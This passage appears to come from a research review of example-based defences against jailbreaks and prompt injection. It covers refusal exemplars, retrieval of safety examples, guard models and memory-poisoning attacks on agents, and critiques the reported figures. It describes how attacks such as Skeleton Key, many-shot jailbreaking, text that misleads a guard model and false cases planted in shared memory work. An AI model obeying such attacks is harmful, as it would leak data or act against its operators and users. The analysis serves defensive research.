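The paper reports the undefended rates inconsistently. The main results, labelled as tests with 32 hostile exemplars, give 39.5% for Qwen and 63.5% for Llama. According to the text on longer attacks, Qwen reached 39.5% only at 256 exemplars, and Llama peaked at 63.5% with 64. The main results may therefore show each model's worst case, which makes the size of the reduction at 32 exemplars uncertain. The low rates with the defence are unaffected.

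The over-refusal tests suggest that a refusal just before the answer doesn't make the model refuse everything. These tests use harmless questions, many of them worded to sound dangerous.

| Model | Test | No defence | One refusal, placed last | Retrained model (MUSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
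| Qwen2.5 7B | OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

Qwen's rate on OKTest doubled, but from a very low level. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and long documents fell by less than one percentage point on all the models tested. Chen and colleagues do not report how often a model refused a harmless question that followed a page of hostile examples, where the context would have given more grounds for refusal. A researcher discussing jailbreaks with a chat model could ask such a question.

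The same exemplar also lowered the ASR of two attacks that work through conversation to 0.0% on every model tested. Without the exemplar, one of these attacks had succeeded in all the AdvBench cases on GPT-4o. A drop to zero on every model deserves an independent check, particularly since one automated classifier did most of the scoring. Chen and colleagues also call for tests with more adaptive attackers. Their exemplar is fixed and now public, so an attacker could write a request designed to get around it.

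### Why the last position might matter

Chen and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaking as a temporary form of training, in which each hostile exemplar shifts the model's internal state much as a step of harmful retraining would. As they increased the number of hostile exemplars from 1 to 16, two models' representations of one fixed harmful question moved steadily from the region of harmful prompts to that of harmless ones. The refusal exemplar is supposed to push the representation back. According to the paper, one is enough because safety training has concentrated the model's refusals in a narrow region, so a single refusal gives a strong push in the right direction.

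That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for position. If one refusal gives such a strong push, it should also have worked at the start, where it lowered the rate by only about six points. The paper's formula also conflicts with how these models process text. It adds the push from the refusal to the model's representation of the question, but the models read from left to right, so a refusal placed after the question cannot change that representation. The refusal must act later, when the model begins to write its answer.

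Recency probably plays a part too, but a simple rule such as influence halving with each step back does not explain both why one final refusal can work and why the attack keeps improving with more exemplars. Suppose each exemplar has half as much influence as the one after it. The hostile exemplars before a final refusal then have a combined influence of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never reaches the refusal's influence of 1. One final refusal would therefore outweigh any number of otherwise equally strong hostile exemplars. But the attack should also stop improving after about five exemplars, and Qwen's undefended rate was still climbing between 32 and 256.

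Putting the refusal last also changed two things at once, since it placed the refusal both close to the answer and after the question. Chen and colleagues did not test a refusal placed after the hostile exemplars but before the question, which would separate the two. If closeness matters, refusals just before the user's message should work almost as well. If the refusal has to follow the question, the developer must insert text after every message the user sends.

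### Longer contexts and longer agent runs

Distance can weaken a defence even without hostile examples. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, September 2026) tested written safety instructions on Qwen3.5-4B against a set of fixed jailbreak templates. Without a defence, 56.0% of the attacks succeeded. A short safety instruction lowered that rate by 20.5 percentage points, and a summary of the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models lowered it by 43.2 points.

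Lowet and Kurzeja then inserted up to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words) of a 1908 book about horses between the instruction and the attack. Protection shrank as the filler grew, and eventually the model did worse with an instruction than without one. The undefended model's resistance also changed, though less regularly, from 44.8% of attacks with no filler to 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with the full amount. By contrast, interventions that changed the model's internal processing at every token kept working at all lengths.

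This result concerns instructions rather than examples. The instruction also always came before the filler, so the test doesn't show whether the defence weakened because the instruction was far from the attack or because the prompt was long. Repeating the instruction after the filler would help distinguish these causes. Even so, the result is consistent with the weak performance of a refusal at the start of a many-shot attack, and it shows that harmless text can be enough to weaken a defence.

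For an agent, the harmless text is the web pages, files and earlier steps that build up during a task. Developers usually put risk-analysis exemplars before the task, which is the position that did worst in the chat experiments. The exemplars stay fairly close to the decision if each call to the model contains only the latest screenshot and a short list of earlier actions, but they get further away at every step if the agent keeps every page it has read. Yang and colleagues' pop-up tests stopped after ten steps, and none of the studies of position or filler tested exemplars in a long agent run, so nobody knows whether an exemplar that works at step 3 still works at step 300.

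One precaution would be to repeat a short exemplar after each new observation, as the hardened instructions in INFUSE repeated a written reminder. An exemplar with a screenshot would cost more to repeat, because providers' caching generally covers only the unchanged beginning of a prompt. The repeated exemplar would also have to show the agent continuing its task, since a plain refusal in the last position might lead the agent to stop.

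Very long runs also make it harder to measure whether a defence works. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports testing agents on harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. Their scores fell markedly from around 100,000 tokens and soon approached zero. The score gives credit for progress on the harmful task, so a low score can mean either that the agent refused or that it could no longer do the task. A defence tested at that length could appear successful only because the agent could no longer carry out the attack.

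### Models that reason before they answer

Most of the models in the refusal experiments answer immediately, but many newer models write out long reasoning first. This could make examples more useful, because the model has time to apply them, or less useful, because the reasoning puts more text between the examples and the answer.

The most direct evidence, from *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is discouraging. The study added three examples to each of two safety instructions. One instruction gave the model a role (a safe and helpful assistant) and the other a task (to give safe answers and refuse harmful requests). The examples were either refusals or harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. Qwen3-8B can run with or without extended reasoning, so the two modes can be compared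 in one model. The table gives the share of safe responses to AdvBench requests under six jailbreaks.

| Mode | Instruction | No exemplars | Three harmless exemplars | Three refusal exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Role | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary | Task | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Reasoning | Role | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| Reasoning | Task | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

In reasoning mode, exemplars made the model less safe in all four combinations, and refusals reduced safety more than harmless exchanges did. With the role instruction, three refusals raised the share of unsafe responses from 9.2% to 22.4%. Each condition had 3,120 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain a change of that size. These rates are still below the 48.0% the model produced with no defence, so the exemplars removed only part of the instruction's protection.

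Refusal examples also did harm in ordinary mode, so reasoning cannot be the whole cause. The comparison included three other models, all in ordinary mode. With the role instruction, refusal examples raised each model's share of safe responses by 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points. With the task instruction, they made almost no difference to one model and lowered the share for the other two by 3.4 and 13.6 points.

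Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that exemplars reinforce a role but distract the model from a task. Their averages slightly overstate this contrast, because only the task instruction's average includes the reasoning mode. Across all four datasets, the average change was slightly negative with either instruction. They propose that exemplars dilute the model's attention to the instruction, which also seems doubtful for three exchanges of a sentence or two each. The paper does not test exemplars without a safety instruction, so it does not contradict the gains that Wei and colleagues measured.

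Research has not settled where reasoning models decide to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) argues that the decision could come at any point in the reasoning, so findings from ordinary chat models may not carry over. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the outcome is already largely predictable when the reasoning begins, and that passages which look like deliberation about safety have little influence on it. If that is right, an example has to influence the model before it starts to reason, because there is little chance to change the outcome afterwards. The same paper warns that many existing defences mainly push models towards refusing, which often increases over-refusal.

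Chen and colleagues' tests of a single refusal in the last position included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers. The refusal cut the ASR of the many-shot attack on HarmBench from 10.5% to 4.2%, and that of a gradually escalating conversation from 57.0% to zero. Ten ordinary refusal exemplars lowered the same two rates only to 9.8% and 55.0%. Exemplars therefore don't always harm reasoning models, and position may matter for them too, but the two studies used different models, attacks and instructions.

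All these examples showed a refusal with no reasoning before it. Risk-analysis examples for agents include reasoning and might suit reasoning models better. A direct test would give one model the same examples with and without the written analysis, in both its ordinary and reasoning modes.

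## Examples of one jailbreak tested against another

None of the agent experiments showed an agent examples of one kind of attack and then tested it on another, but *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ran that test on three chat models. It gave the models refusal exemplars that contained one jailbreak, then attacked them with a different one. These exemplars gave some protection, but no more than refusals of plain harmful requests did, and much less than exemplars containing the jailbreak used in the attack.

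The three models were small and open: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Chen and colleagues presented the work at a workshop as a poster in July 2025. They are a different group from the one that tested a single refusal placed last.

### How Safety Context Retrieval works

The chat defences in earlier sections put the same refusals in every prompt, while Safety Context Retrieval picks new ones from a large store for each request.

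1. The developer fills the store with plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 pairs based on a public dataset.
2. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests and adds the disguised requests to the store, each with a refusal. The main experiments used 100 for each jailbreak.
3. When a user sends a message, an embedding model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The program then finds the stored requests with the most similar vectors.
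4. The program puts the best matches, usually four, into the prompt with their refusals, ahead of the user's message.

A model that complies with a jailbreak will not write a refusal of it, so the developer needs another source of refusals for step 2. Chen and colleagues send a model the undisguised request, which most models already refuse, and pair that refusal with the disguised request. This can run automatically, with a person checking some of the results.

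For two of the three jailbreaks in the study, the store needed only 8 to 16 exemplars of the jailbreak, among up to 50,000 others, for nearly everything the search retrieved to be of the right kind. Both jailbreaks surround a changing request with largely fixed wording, which probably makes them easy to match. The test prompts used the same versions of the jailbreaks as the store, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker rewrote the fixed wording.

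### Exemplars of the wrong jailbreak

The transfer test used two jailbreaks. In Skeleton Key, the attacker tells the model that its rules have changed and that it should attach a warning to harmful content instead of refusing. ReNeLLM rewrites a harmful request and places it inside an ordinary-looking task, such as filling in a table. The results table shows how often Skeleton Key succeeded with different examples in the prompt. The general refusals are examples that contain no jailbreak, following the method of Wei and colleagues.

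| Exemplars in the prompt | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 42.9% | 65.3% | 53.4% |
| General refusals | 32.6% | 48.0% | 41.2% | 40.6% |
| Refusals of ReNeLLM | 38.8% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| Retrieved, with Skeleton Key in the store | 10.2% | 32.6% | 18.4% | 20.4% |

Nearly all the percentages fit a test of 98 prompts per model, or 294 in total. If that was the test size, Skeleton Key succeeded 157 times with no examples, 125 times with ReNeLLM examples and 60 times with examples of Skeleton Key itself. The ReNeLLM examples therefore prevented 32 successes, about a third of the 97 prevented by the Skeleton Key examples.

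That third probably has little to do with ReNeLLM. Examples of general refusals did at least as well, so the ReNeLLM examples seem to have made the models readier to refuse harmful requests in general. If the models had learned from ReNeLLM that attackers disguise their requests, they should have resisted Skeleton Key better than models that had seen no disguise.

The effect differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. General refusals cut successful attacks on Llama by more than a third but gave Qwen no measurable protection. Qwen's ASR rose from 42.9% to 48.0% with them, but that is only five more successes in 98 attempts and could easily be chance. Even matched exemplars prevented only ten successes on Qwen, too few to rule out chance.

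The mismatched and matched conditions differed in more than the jailbreak. In the matched condition, the program chose exemplars separately for each request, so they could also resemble the request in topic. It also added an instruction to be safe and ethical before the exemplars and again just before the user's message. The instruction alone is unlikely to explain the result, because a similar reminder without exemplars left Skeleton Key's average ASR at 39.5%. A cleaner test would have kept the retrieval and the instruction but removed the Skeleton Key exemplars from the store.

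Chen and colleagues also tested transfer in only one direction. They did not report whether Skeleton Key exemplars protect a model against ReNeLLM.

### Why general refusals stop some attacks better than others

The same general refusals worked much better against other jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that translates the harmful request into Marathi. The table gives the average ASR across the three models.

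| Jailbreak | No defence | Written reminder | General refusals | Retrieval with matched exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

General refusals removed about 87% of the successful translation attacks, 65% of the successful ReNeLLM attacks and 24% of the successful Skeleton Key attacks. (The last row gives 40.8% where the transfer test gave 40.6%, because the paper reports two slightly different values for Mistral.)

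The way each jailbreak works may explain the order. Translation changes the language of a request but leaves it openly harmful, so a model that understands the language can apply what the exemplars show. ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, so the model has to recognise it first. Skeleton Key can leave the request undisguised because it gives the model a reason to think its usual rule no longer applies. Exemplars of ordinary refusals demonstrate the rule but may not counter that reason. This explanation is a guess based on three attacks, and Chen and colleagues did not test it.

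The translation result is also weaker evidence about exemplars than the other results. The attack rarely worked even without a defence, and it worked least often on Mistral (4%), the model most vulnerable to the other two jailbreaks. Mistral's Marathi may have been too poor to produce a harmful answer. With 300 attempts in total, about five succeeded against general refusals and none against retrieval, a difference too small to show that matched exemplars helped.

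### Matching the topic as well as the attack

Retrieval also improved protection against four jailbreaks, although the store, as the paper describes it, contained no examples of them. It held only plain harmful requests with refusals, so the search could match a request's subject but not how the attacker had disguised it.

| Jailbreak | No defence | General refusals | Retrieval, no exemplars of the jailbreak |
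|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, a computer-generated string | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| 50 hostile exemplars | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP, a branching search for rewrites | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |

This result is more encouraging for transfer than the Skeleton Key test. A developer who has never seen an attack can still prepare refusals on the subjects attackers are likely to ask about, and the choice of examples then makes a noticeable difference. The paper reports no result for the written instruction around the retrieved examples alone, so that instruction may account for part of the improvement.

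Retrieval helped least against the two rewriting attacks, PAIR and TAP. A rewritten request may look more like a story or a work assignment than the plain request it came from, and the search would then tend to return less relevant refusals.

Another reason the instruction complicates the comparison is that it describes safe answering as the model's task. Wang and colleagues found that adding fixed examples to this kind of instruction lowered the share of safe answers by up to 21.2%. Retrieved examples may avoid this problem because they are relevant to the request, but nobody has compared fixed and retrieved examples under the same instruction.

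It is also unclear how often retrieval makes a model refuse harmless requests. The store contains only harmful requests, so even a question about cooking is preceded by four refusals. Chen and colleagues found that average scores changed little on programming (from 64.4% to 68.0%) and mathematics (from 70.3% to 69.1%), and not at all on general knowledge. But those questions sound nothing like the requests in the exemplars. Harmless questions that do, such as how a poison works or how to report a fraud, would be a more informative test.

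### Two, three or four retrieved examples

Using more than two retrieved exemplars made little difference. Across Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the average ASR was 55.9% with no defence, 18.5% with two exemplars, 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four. Chen and colleagues describe this as improvement with more exemplars, but in a test of about 594 prompts, adding a third corresponds to roughly five fewer successful attacks, and adding a fourth to roughly a further eight.

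Individual results also rose and fell as exemplars were added. On Qwen, Skeleton Key succeeded 34.7% of the time with two exemplars, 43.9% with three and 32.6% with four. The rate with three was slightly above the undefended 42.9%, even though the exemplars showed the same jailbreak. The pattern resembles the pop-up results, with a large benefit from the first few exemplars and mostly noise afterwards. The comparison starts at two exemplars, so it can't show whether one would have been enough.

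The paper also claims that four exemplars bring the average ASR below 10%, but that average covers different attacks from the 16.2%. It comes from a preliminary study that also included translation, an attack whose ASR fell to zero with matched exemplars in the main results. The main results average 10.0% across all three jailbreaks (0.0%, 20.4% and 9.7%), close to the claim, and about 15% without translation.

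The remaining gap, between 15% and 16.2%, comes from ReNeLLM. The paper reports ReNeLLM's ASR on Qwen with four exemplars as 15% in one place and 21% in another. The models always output the most likely next word, so identical runs should have given the same result, and something in the set-up must have differed.

For a developer, the results for a particular attack matter more than the averages. Four exemplars stopped every ReNeLLM attempt on Llama, but about a third of Skeleton Key attempts still succeeded on Qwen.

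### Responding to an attack seen once

Safety Context Retrieval took its Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM prompts from the earlier benchmark in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). That paper starts from the view that no defence stops every jailbreak, so developers should learn to block new ones soon after they appear. Its benchmark gives a defence one or a few successful attacks of each type and measures how well the defence stops later ones.

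It covers six types of jailbreak, which the paper calls strategies: Skeleton Key, ReNeLLM, PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking, conversations that escalate gradually, and requests in code. Each test set uses a different 100 harmful requests, so a defence cannot succeed by memorising requests.

Peng and colleagues also held out a variant of each strategy to serve as the benchmark's out-of-distribution attacks. For example, they moved ReNeLLM's hidden request from a table or program into a paragraph, and replaced the codes in the last strategy with Morse code. The defence has seen at least one example of every strategy, so in the terms used for pop-ups, these are new variants of a known attack, not new categories. The benchmark therefore doesn't repeat the cross-jailbreak test.

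The defences protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Two of the five adapted Llama Guard 2, a model that screens incoming prompts. Before any defence was prepared, a language model used the observed jailbreaks to generate 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation.

The strongest defence retrained the guard on these imitations, the observed attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. With one observed attack per strategy, it cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on the held-out variants. The researchers adjusted the guard's threshold to keep the share of refused prompts the same as before training, and refusals of ordinary user questions rose only slightly.

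### Showing the guard examples or retraining it

Another defence in the benchmark gave the guard the same information in the form of examples. The program compared each incoming prompt with the observed attacks and their imitations, and placed the five most similar ones in the guard's prompt. Two prompts counted as more similar when the angle between their vectors was smaller. Safety Context Retrieval uses almost the same search, but its examples help a chat model refuse an attack, while these help a guard recognise one.

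Peng and colleagues show the few-shot guard's ASR only in graphs, so how far it fell behind retraining is uncertain. Their text is clear, however, that retraining gave the largest reductions on both the familiar attacks and the variants. Retraining was also one of only two methods they credit with cutting the ASR more than 15-fold after observing a single attack per strategy. The other method, which searched prompts for suspicious patterns of characters, lost more of its effect on the variants than the few-shot guard did.

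The comparison is fairer than most, because both defences used the same guard and were tested on the same attacks. But retraining also used thousands of harmless prompts and an adjusted threshold, whereas the few-shot guard's examples, as the appendix describes them, were all jailbreaks. Adding harmless examples might have helped it tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Five close matches may also be near copies of one another, in which case the guard would learn less from them than from five varied examples.

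Without the imitations, the retrained guard let through an average of 12% of attacks across the familiar and held-out sets. With the full 1,000 imitations per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. Using a larger model to write the imitations improved retraining but helped the other defences little.

When there were no imitations, a written addition to the user's prompt, tailored to the observed attack, worked better than retraining, but it hardly improved as imitations accumulated. This gives some support to prompt-based defences in the first hours after an attack appears, before a developer has generated data and retrained anything. The addition contained no examples, so the result is at most indirect evidence for using them.

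Some of the imitations failed to reproduce the attack, and at least one kept the original's framing but asked for something harmless. A classifier trained on 6,000 examples can probably tolerate a few bad ones, but a faulty imitation used as one of five exemplars in a prompt makes up a fifth of the guard's examples.

Attackers can also manipulate a guard. Ordinary many-shot jailbreaking never got past Llama Guard 2, so Peng and colleagues added text that misled the guard about whether the messages were safe. This worked because the guard is a language model and tends to follow instructions in the prompts it is supposed to judge. Adding exemplars to the guard's prompt does not remove that weakness.

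Chen and colleagues argue that retrieval is preferable to this kind of retraining because repeated training is expensive and can damage what a model already knows, but they did not compare the two defences directly. Matched exemplars reduced Skeleton Key's ASR by 62% and ReNeLLM's by 83%. The average reduction from retraining was much larger, at 99.6%, but it was measured with different target models, different judges and a different mix of attacks.

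### Leaving out a whole family of attacks

Some recent work on trained defences uses a stricter test, which leaves an entire family of attacks out of training and then tests the defence on it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this with four families of attacks meant to make a model reveal its developer's instructions. Its detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family and raised no false alarms. But all four families have the same aim, so the detector could learn to recognise attempts to extract the instructions without learning anything more general about attacks.

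*AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains on just one family of harmful prompts. The method adjusts some of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. The model rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone, 98.32% after training on human-written jailbreaks alone, and 97.18% after training on computer-generated strings alone. Training on plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak together gave 96.58%. The model refused between 10% and 11.5% of requests in the over-refusal test, whichever data it had trained on.

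In both this experiment and the Skeleton Key test, examples of plain harmful requests helped about as much as examples of disguised ones against another kind of attack. But retraining on plain requests was enough to reject nearly all attacks, while few-shot examples of plain requests still let Skeleton Key through about 40% of the time. The models and attacks differed, so these results don't measure how much retraining adds, but they suggest that the attacks may not be the only reason for poor transfer.

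Retraining doesn't guarantee transfer either, as the text detector that Liu and colleagues trained on malicious posts showed.

A similar test for agents could take the nine exemplars that Yang and colleagues wrote and remove the three for the attack under test.

### Examples observed, generated and shown

When a paper says that a few examples are enough, "a few examples" can mean a few attacks the developer has seen or a few exemplars in the prompt. The two counts can differ by a factor of hundreds.

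| Defence | Attacks observed | Examples prepared for each attack | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-analysis exemplars | one known design per attack | 3, written by hand | 1 to 3, possibly 9 |
| Safety Context Retrieval | 100 samples per jailbreak | 100, with automatic refusals | 2 to 4 |
| Few-shot guard | 1 or more per strategy | 1,000 imitations, plus those observed | 5 |
| Retrained guard | 1 or more per strategy | 1,000 imitations, plus those observed | none |

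The number of attacks observed determines how soon a developer can respond, because each attack must first happen or be found by a tester. Preparing more examples takes more work and computing beforehand. The number of examples in the prompt affects the cost of every call to the model, and the theory of refusal exemplars concerns only this number.

Rapid Response achieved its main result with one observed attack per strategy, but it also used 1,000 imitations of each attack. Safety Context Retrieval put exemplars in the prompt, choosing the closest matches from a pool of 100. The results for different numbers of exemplars therefore do not show that any four exemplars of Skeleton Key, written in advance, would have worked as well as the best four of 100.

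A developer using Safety Context Retrieval may not need to observe 100 attacks. If a jailbreak has fixed wording, the developer can apply it to any number of harmful requests after seeing it once. PAIR generates new wording each time, so seeing it once is much less useful. Chen and colleagues estimate that tens of examples per attack are sufficient.

### What carries over to agents

An agent developer could prepare exemplars in the same way. After seeing one deceptive pop-up, the developer could draw it over dozens of pages, vary its text and colours, and have a model write the risk analysis for each. This would test whether variety helps an agent recognise new designs, a question the pop-up experiments left open.

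The cross-jailbreak result is also the closest available evidence on how well examples of pop-up attacks would protect an agent against hidden form fields. It suggests that general caution would help somewhat, but that having seen a different attack would help little. This evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of text attacks on small chat models. The protection from general refusals also varied too much between jailbreaks to predict the size of the benefit.

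Searching for similar attacks would be harder for an agent. A jailbreak such as Skeleton Key makes up most of the prompt, so it strongly influences the vector. The label of a hidden field, by contrast, may be a few words in thousands of lines of HTML, so a search based on the whole page might return examples from similar websites instead of examples of similar attacks. Searching each element separately could avoid this but would require many more comparisons.

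The agent would also have to search for examples repeatedly, because an attack can appear on any page it visits. In the chat experiment, adding four retrieved examples raised the time for a general knowledge test from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, and the embedding model nearly doubled the memory required. A smaller embedding model, like the one behind the few-shot guard, would reduce this overhead. Some researchers have agents retrieve examples from their own past tasks, which raises separate questions about what the agent stores.

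A developer can't copy refusals unchanged into an agent's store of examples, because each example needs a correct next action as well as a warning. The store would also need benign examples, which the chat models' store lacked.

Responding quickly also works only if someone notices the attack and the first successes do limited harm. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on the approach when a single harmful output could cause serious damage. An agent can transfer money or install a program in one step. To succeed in Gray Swan's competition, an attack generally had to leave no sign in the agent's reply, so a developer who waits for users to report an injection may never get the first example.

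## Examples retrieved from an agent's memory

An agent that works for months handles far more cases than a developer could write up as examples. If the system stores those cases, it can find the few that most resemble the current one and put them in the prompt as examples, much as Safety Context Retrieval did with refusals. The developer no longer has to guess which examples the agent will need. But the examples are only as good as the stored cases, and other people may be able to influence what the system stores.

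### One retrieval, step by step

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind called *GuardAgent*, a guard model that checks another agent's actions against rules its operator has written. In one test, the other agent answers questions from a hospital's databases, and the rules list which databases physicians, nurses and general administrators may use. If an administrator asks for a patient's lab results, the check goes as follows.

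1. The hospital agent writes and runs a program that gets the answer from the lab database.
2. GuardAgent compares the question and the agent's log with those of the cases in its memory. It uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. Turning "ward 3" into "ward 12" takes two.
3. It selects the k cases with the smallest distance, where k is a number the developer sets. Each case contains an earlier question, the agent's log, a plan for checking it and the code that did the checking.
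4. The model reads the rules, the retrieved cases and the new question, then plans its own check: find the user's role, list the databases that role may use, list the ones the agent used, and compare the lists.
5. The model turns the plan into a short program, again with the retrieved cases as a guide. The program finds that the lab database is not on the administrator's list, so GuardAgent withholds the answer and names the database.

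Levenshtein distance compares spelling, not meaning, so two questions with the same wording about different patients count as close, while a question and its paraphrase can count as distant.

The hospital agent's exemplars show the model how to turn a rule already in its prompt into a check. The user in these cases lacks permission but is not attacking the agent. Learning to apply a written rule is probably easier than learning to recognise a deception, which is what the pop-up exemplars teach.

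### How many examples GuardAgent needed

Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on 316 hospital requests and on 200 web tasks with six invented rules, such as no hotel bookings for users under 18. Using GPT-4, they varied the number of exemplars on both sets and concluded that very few were enough for decent performance. They plot these results but give exact figures only for the default settings, where GuardAgent judged 98.7% of the hospital requests correctly with one exemplar and 90.0% of the web tasks with three. Its only errors on the web tasks were missed violations, 20 of the 100 in the set.

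GPT-4 with the same number of exemplars and no generated code did nearly as well on the hospital requests (97.5%) but less well on the web tasks (82.5%). Putting the rules in the agents' own system prompts was less accurate, at 81.0% on the hospital requests and 77.5% on the web tasks, and the hospital agent correctly answered only 3.2% of the questions it was allowed to answer.

It is less clear that choosing similar cases helped. The memory began with only as many handwritten examples as the prompt would hold, so at first every search returned all of them. In a separate test, Xiang and colleagues retrieved the least similar cases instead of the most similar. Accuracy on the hospital requests fell from 98.7% to 98.1%, a difference of two requests. On the web tasks they report a larger fall, from 90.0% to 84.0%, but the 84.0% doesn't match their other figures for that test. GuardAgent reportedly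 caught 79 of the 100 violations and raised no false alarms, which would make its accuracy 89.5%, only one task short of 90.0%.

### Stored checks in AGrail

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) stores safety checks instead of whole cases. For an action such as moving a file, the memory might hold a check that no file of the same name already exists at the destination. When an agent proposes an action, a model rewrites it in general terms, and the system looks up the closest action in memory. A second model revises the checks stored with that action, adding missing ones and merging duplicates. A third carries out the checks, deletes any that seem unnecessary, and saves the rest to memory. If any check fails, AGrail blocks the action.

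Luo and colleagues measured the effect of this memory on GuardAgent's web tasks. They compared a guard with no memory, one with a memory built on training tasks and then frozen, and one with a memory that kept updating during the test. The table shows the share of correct judgements, averaged over three runs.

| Test tasks | Model | No memory | Frozen memory | Updating memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
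| In-distribution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| In-distribution | GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% | 70.9% | 74.1% or 84.1% |
| Out-of-distribution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.7% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | GPT-4o-mini | 65.9% | 68.0% | 77.8% |

The paper gives two values for one cell. The lower, 74.1%, is probably right because it is consistent with the precision and recall reported beside it.

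Memory helped in every row, but the in-distribution test had only about 40 tasks per run, so Claude's improvement from 95.6% to 99.1% amounts to one or two tasks. GPT-4o-mini's results also varied a lot between runs. With updating memory, the standard deviation was 8.6 percentage points in-distribution and 6.1 out-of-distribution.

For Claude, the benefit of memory was fewer false alarms. Without memory it caught every violation, but only 81.5% of its alarms on the out-of-distribution tasks were correct. Updating memory raised that share to 91.1%, while the share of violations it caught fell slightly, to 98.0%.

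"Out-of-distribution" here means only that the test tasks came from different kinds of website. The same six rules applied, and nobody was attacking the agent. The test shows some transfer to new sites but does not measure transfer to a new category of attack.

A second test moved the memory from the web tasks to 100 of GuardAgent's hospital requests. Without the memory, Claude and GPT-4o both judged all 100 correctly. With it, Claude still judged all 100 correctly, but GPT-4o missed six violations. The test therefore showed some harm for GPT-4o and could not have shown a benefit for either model, although Luo and colleagues describe the result as strong transferability.

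AGrail's closest evidence of learning an attack comes from a test on 80 cases from AdvWeb, which adds invisible text to web pages to mislead agents. With GPT-4o, about seven attacks got past the guard, all in the first 30 cases. Luo and colleagues interpret those 30 cases as a learning phase. That is plausible, but the later cases may have been easier, and only running the same cases in the same order without memory could rule that out. All 80 cases also used the same kind of attack.

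AGrail also stopped most hidden-field attacks. With Claude, it let through 6% of one group and 28% of another. However, Luo and colleagues had given it a tool designed for that attack, which picks the field with the shortest label and the fewest warnings, so the result is weak evidence that the memory helped.

### When the memory contains false cases

A developer who writes a fixed set of examples controls every word, but if an agent stores its users' requests and later retrieves them as examples, those users, including any attackers, control some of the wording.

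*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies this risk in an agent that answers questions about health records. All the hospital's staff share the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can ask questions but cannot edit the memory. Some of the attacker's questions falsely link one patient to another's record, and the agent stores them. When a colleague later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve the false cases as examples and may then answer with the wrong patient's data. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the agent gives the wrong patient's data.

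The researchers compared an empty memory with one that already held correct cases. They also varied how many cases the system retrieved.

| Memory before the attack | Cases retrieved | ASR, GPT-4o-mini | ASR, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Correct cases | 3 | 6% to 7% | 0% |
| Correct cases | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Correct cases | 10 | 38% | 27% |

A few correct cases almost stopped the attack, yet retrieving more cases made it succeed more often. These results could both be explained if the correct cases resembled the colleague's question more closely than the false ones did. Retrieval puts the nearest cases in memory into the prompt whether they are correct or false, so a wider search would then include false cases that a narrow one leaves out.

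In the study's tests with five and ten retrieved cases, the memory started with six correct cases and the attacker added four false ones. If the false ones ranked fourth to seventh in similarity, retrieving three cases would bring none of them into the prompt, and retrieving five would bring two. Retrieving ten would bring all four, because the memory would hold only ten cases. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this pattern. Its share of trials with a successful injection rose from 26% with three retrieved cases to 50% with five and 100% with ten. For this model, a successful injection seems to mean that a false case reached the prompt.

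Correct cases also seem to help when they share the prompt with false ones. On GPT-4o-mini, every trial counted as a successful injection both with an empty memory and with ten cases retrieved, but the attack success rate fell from 62% with the empty memory to 38% with the ten cases. The order of the cases may also matter, since position strongly affected refusals in chat models, but the study did not vary it.

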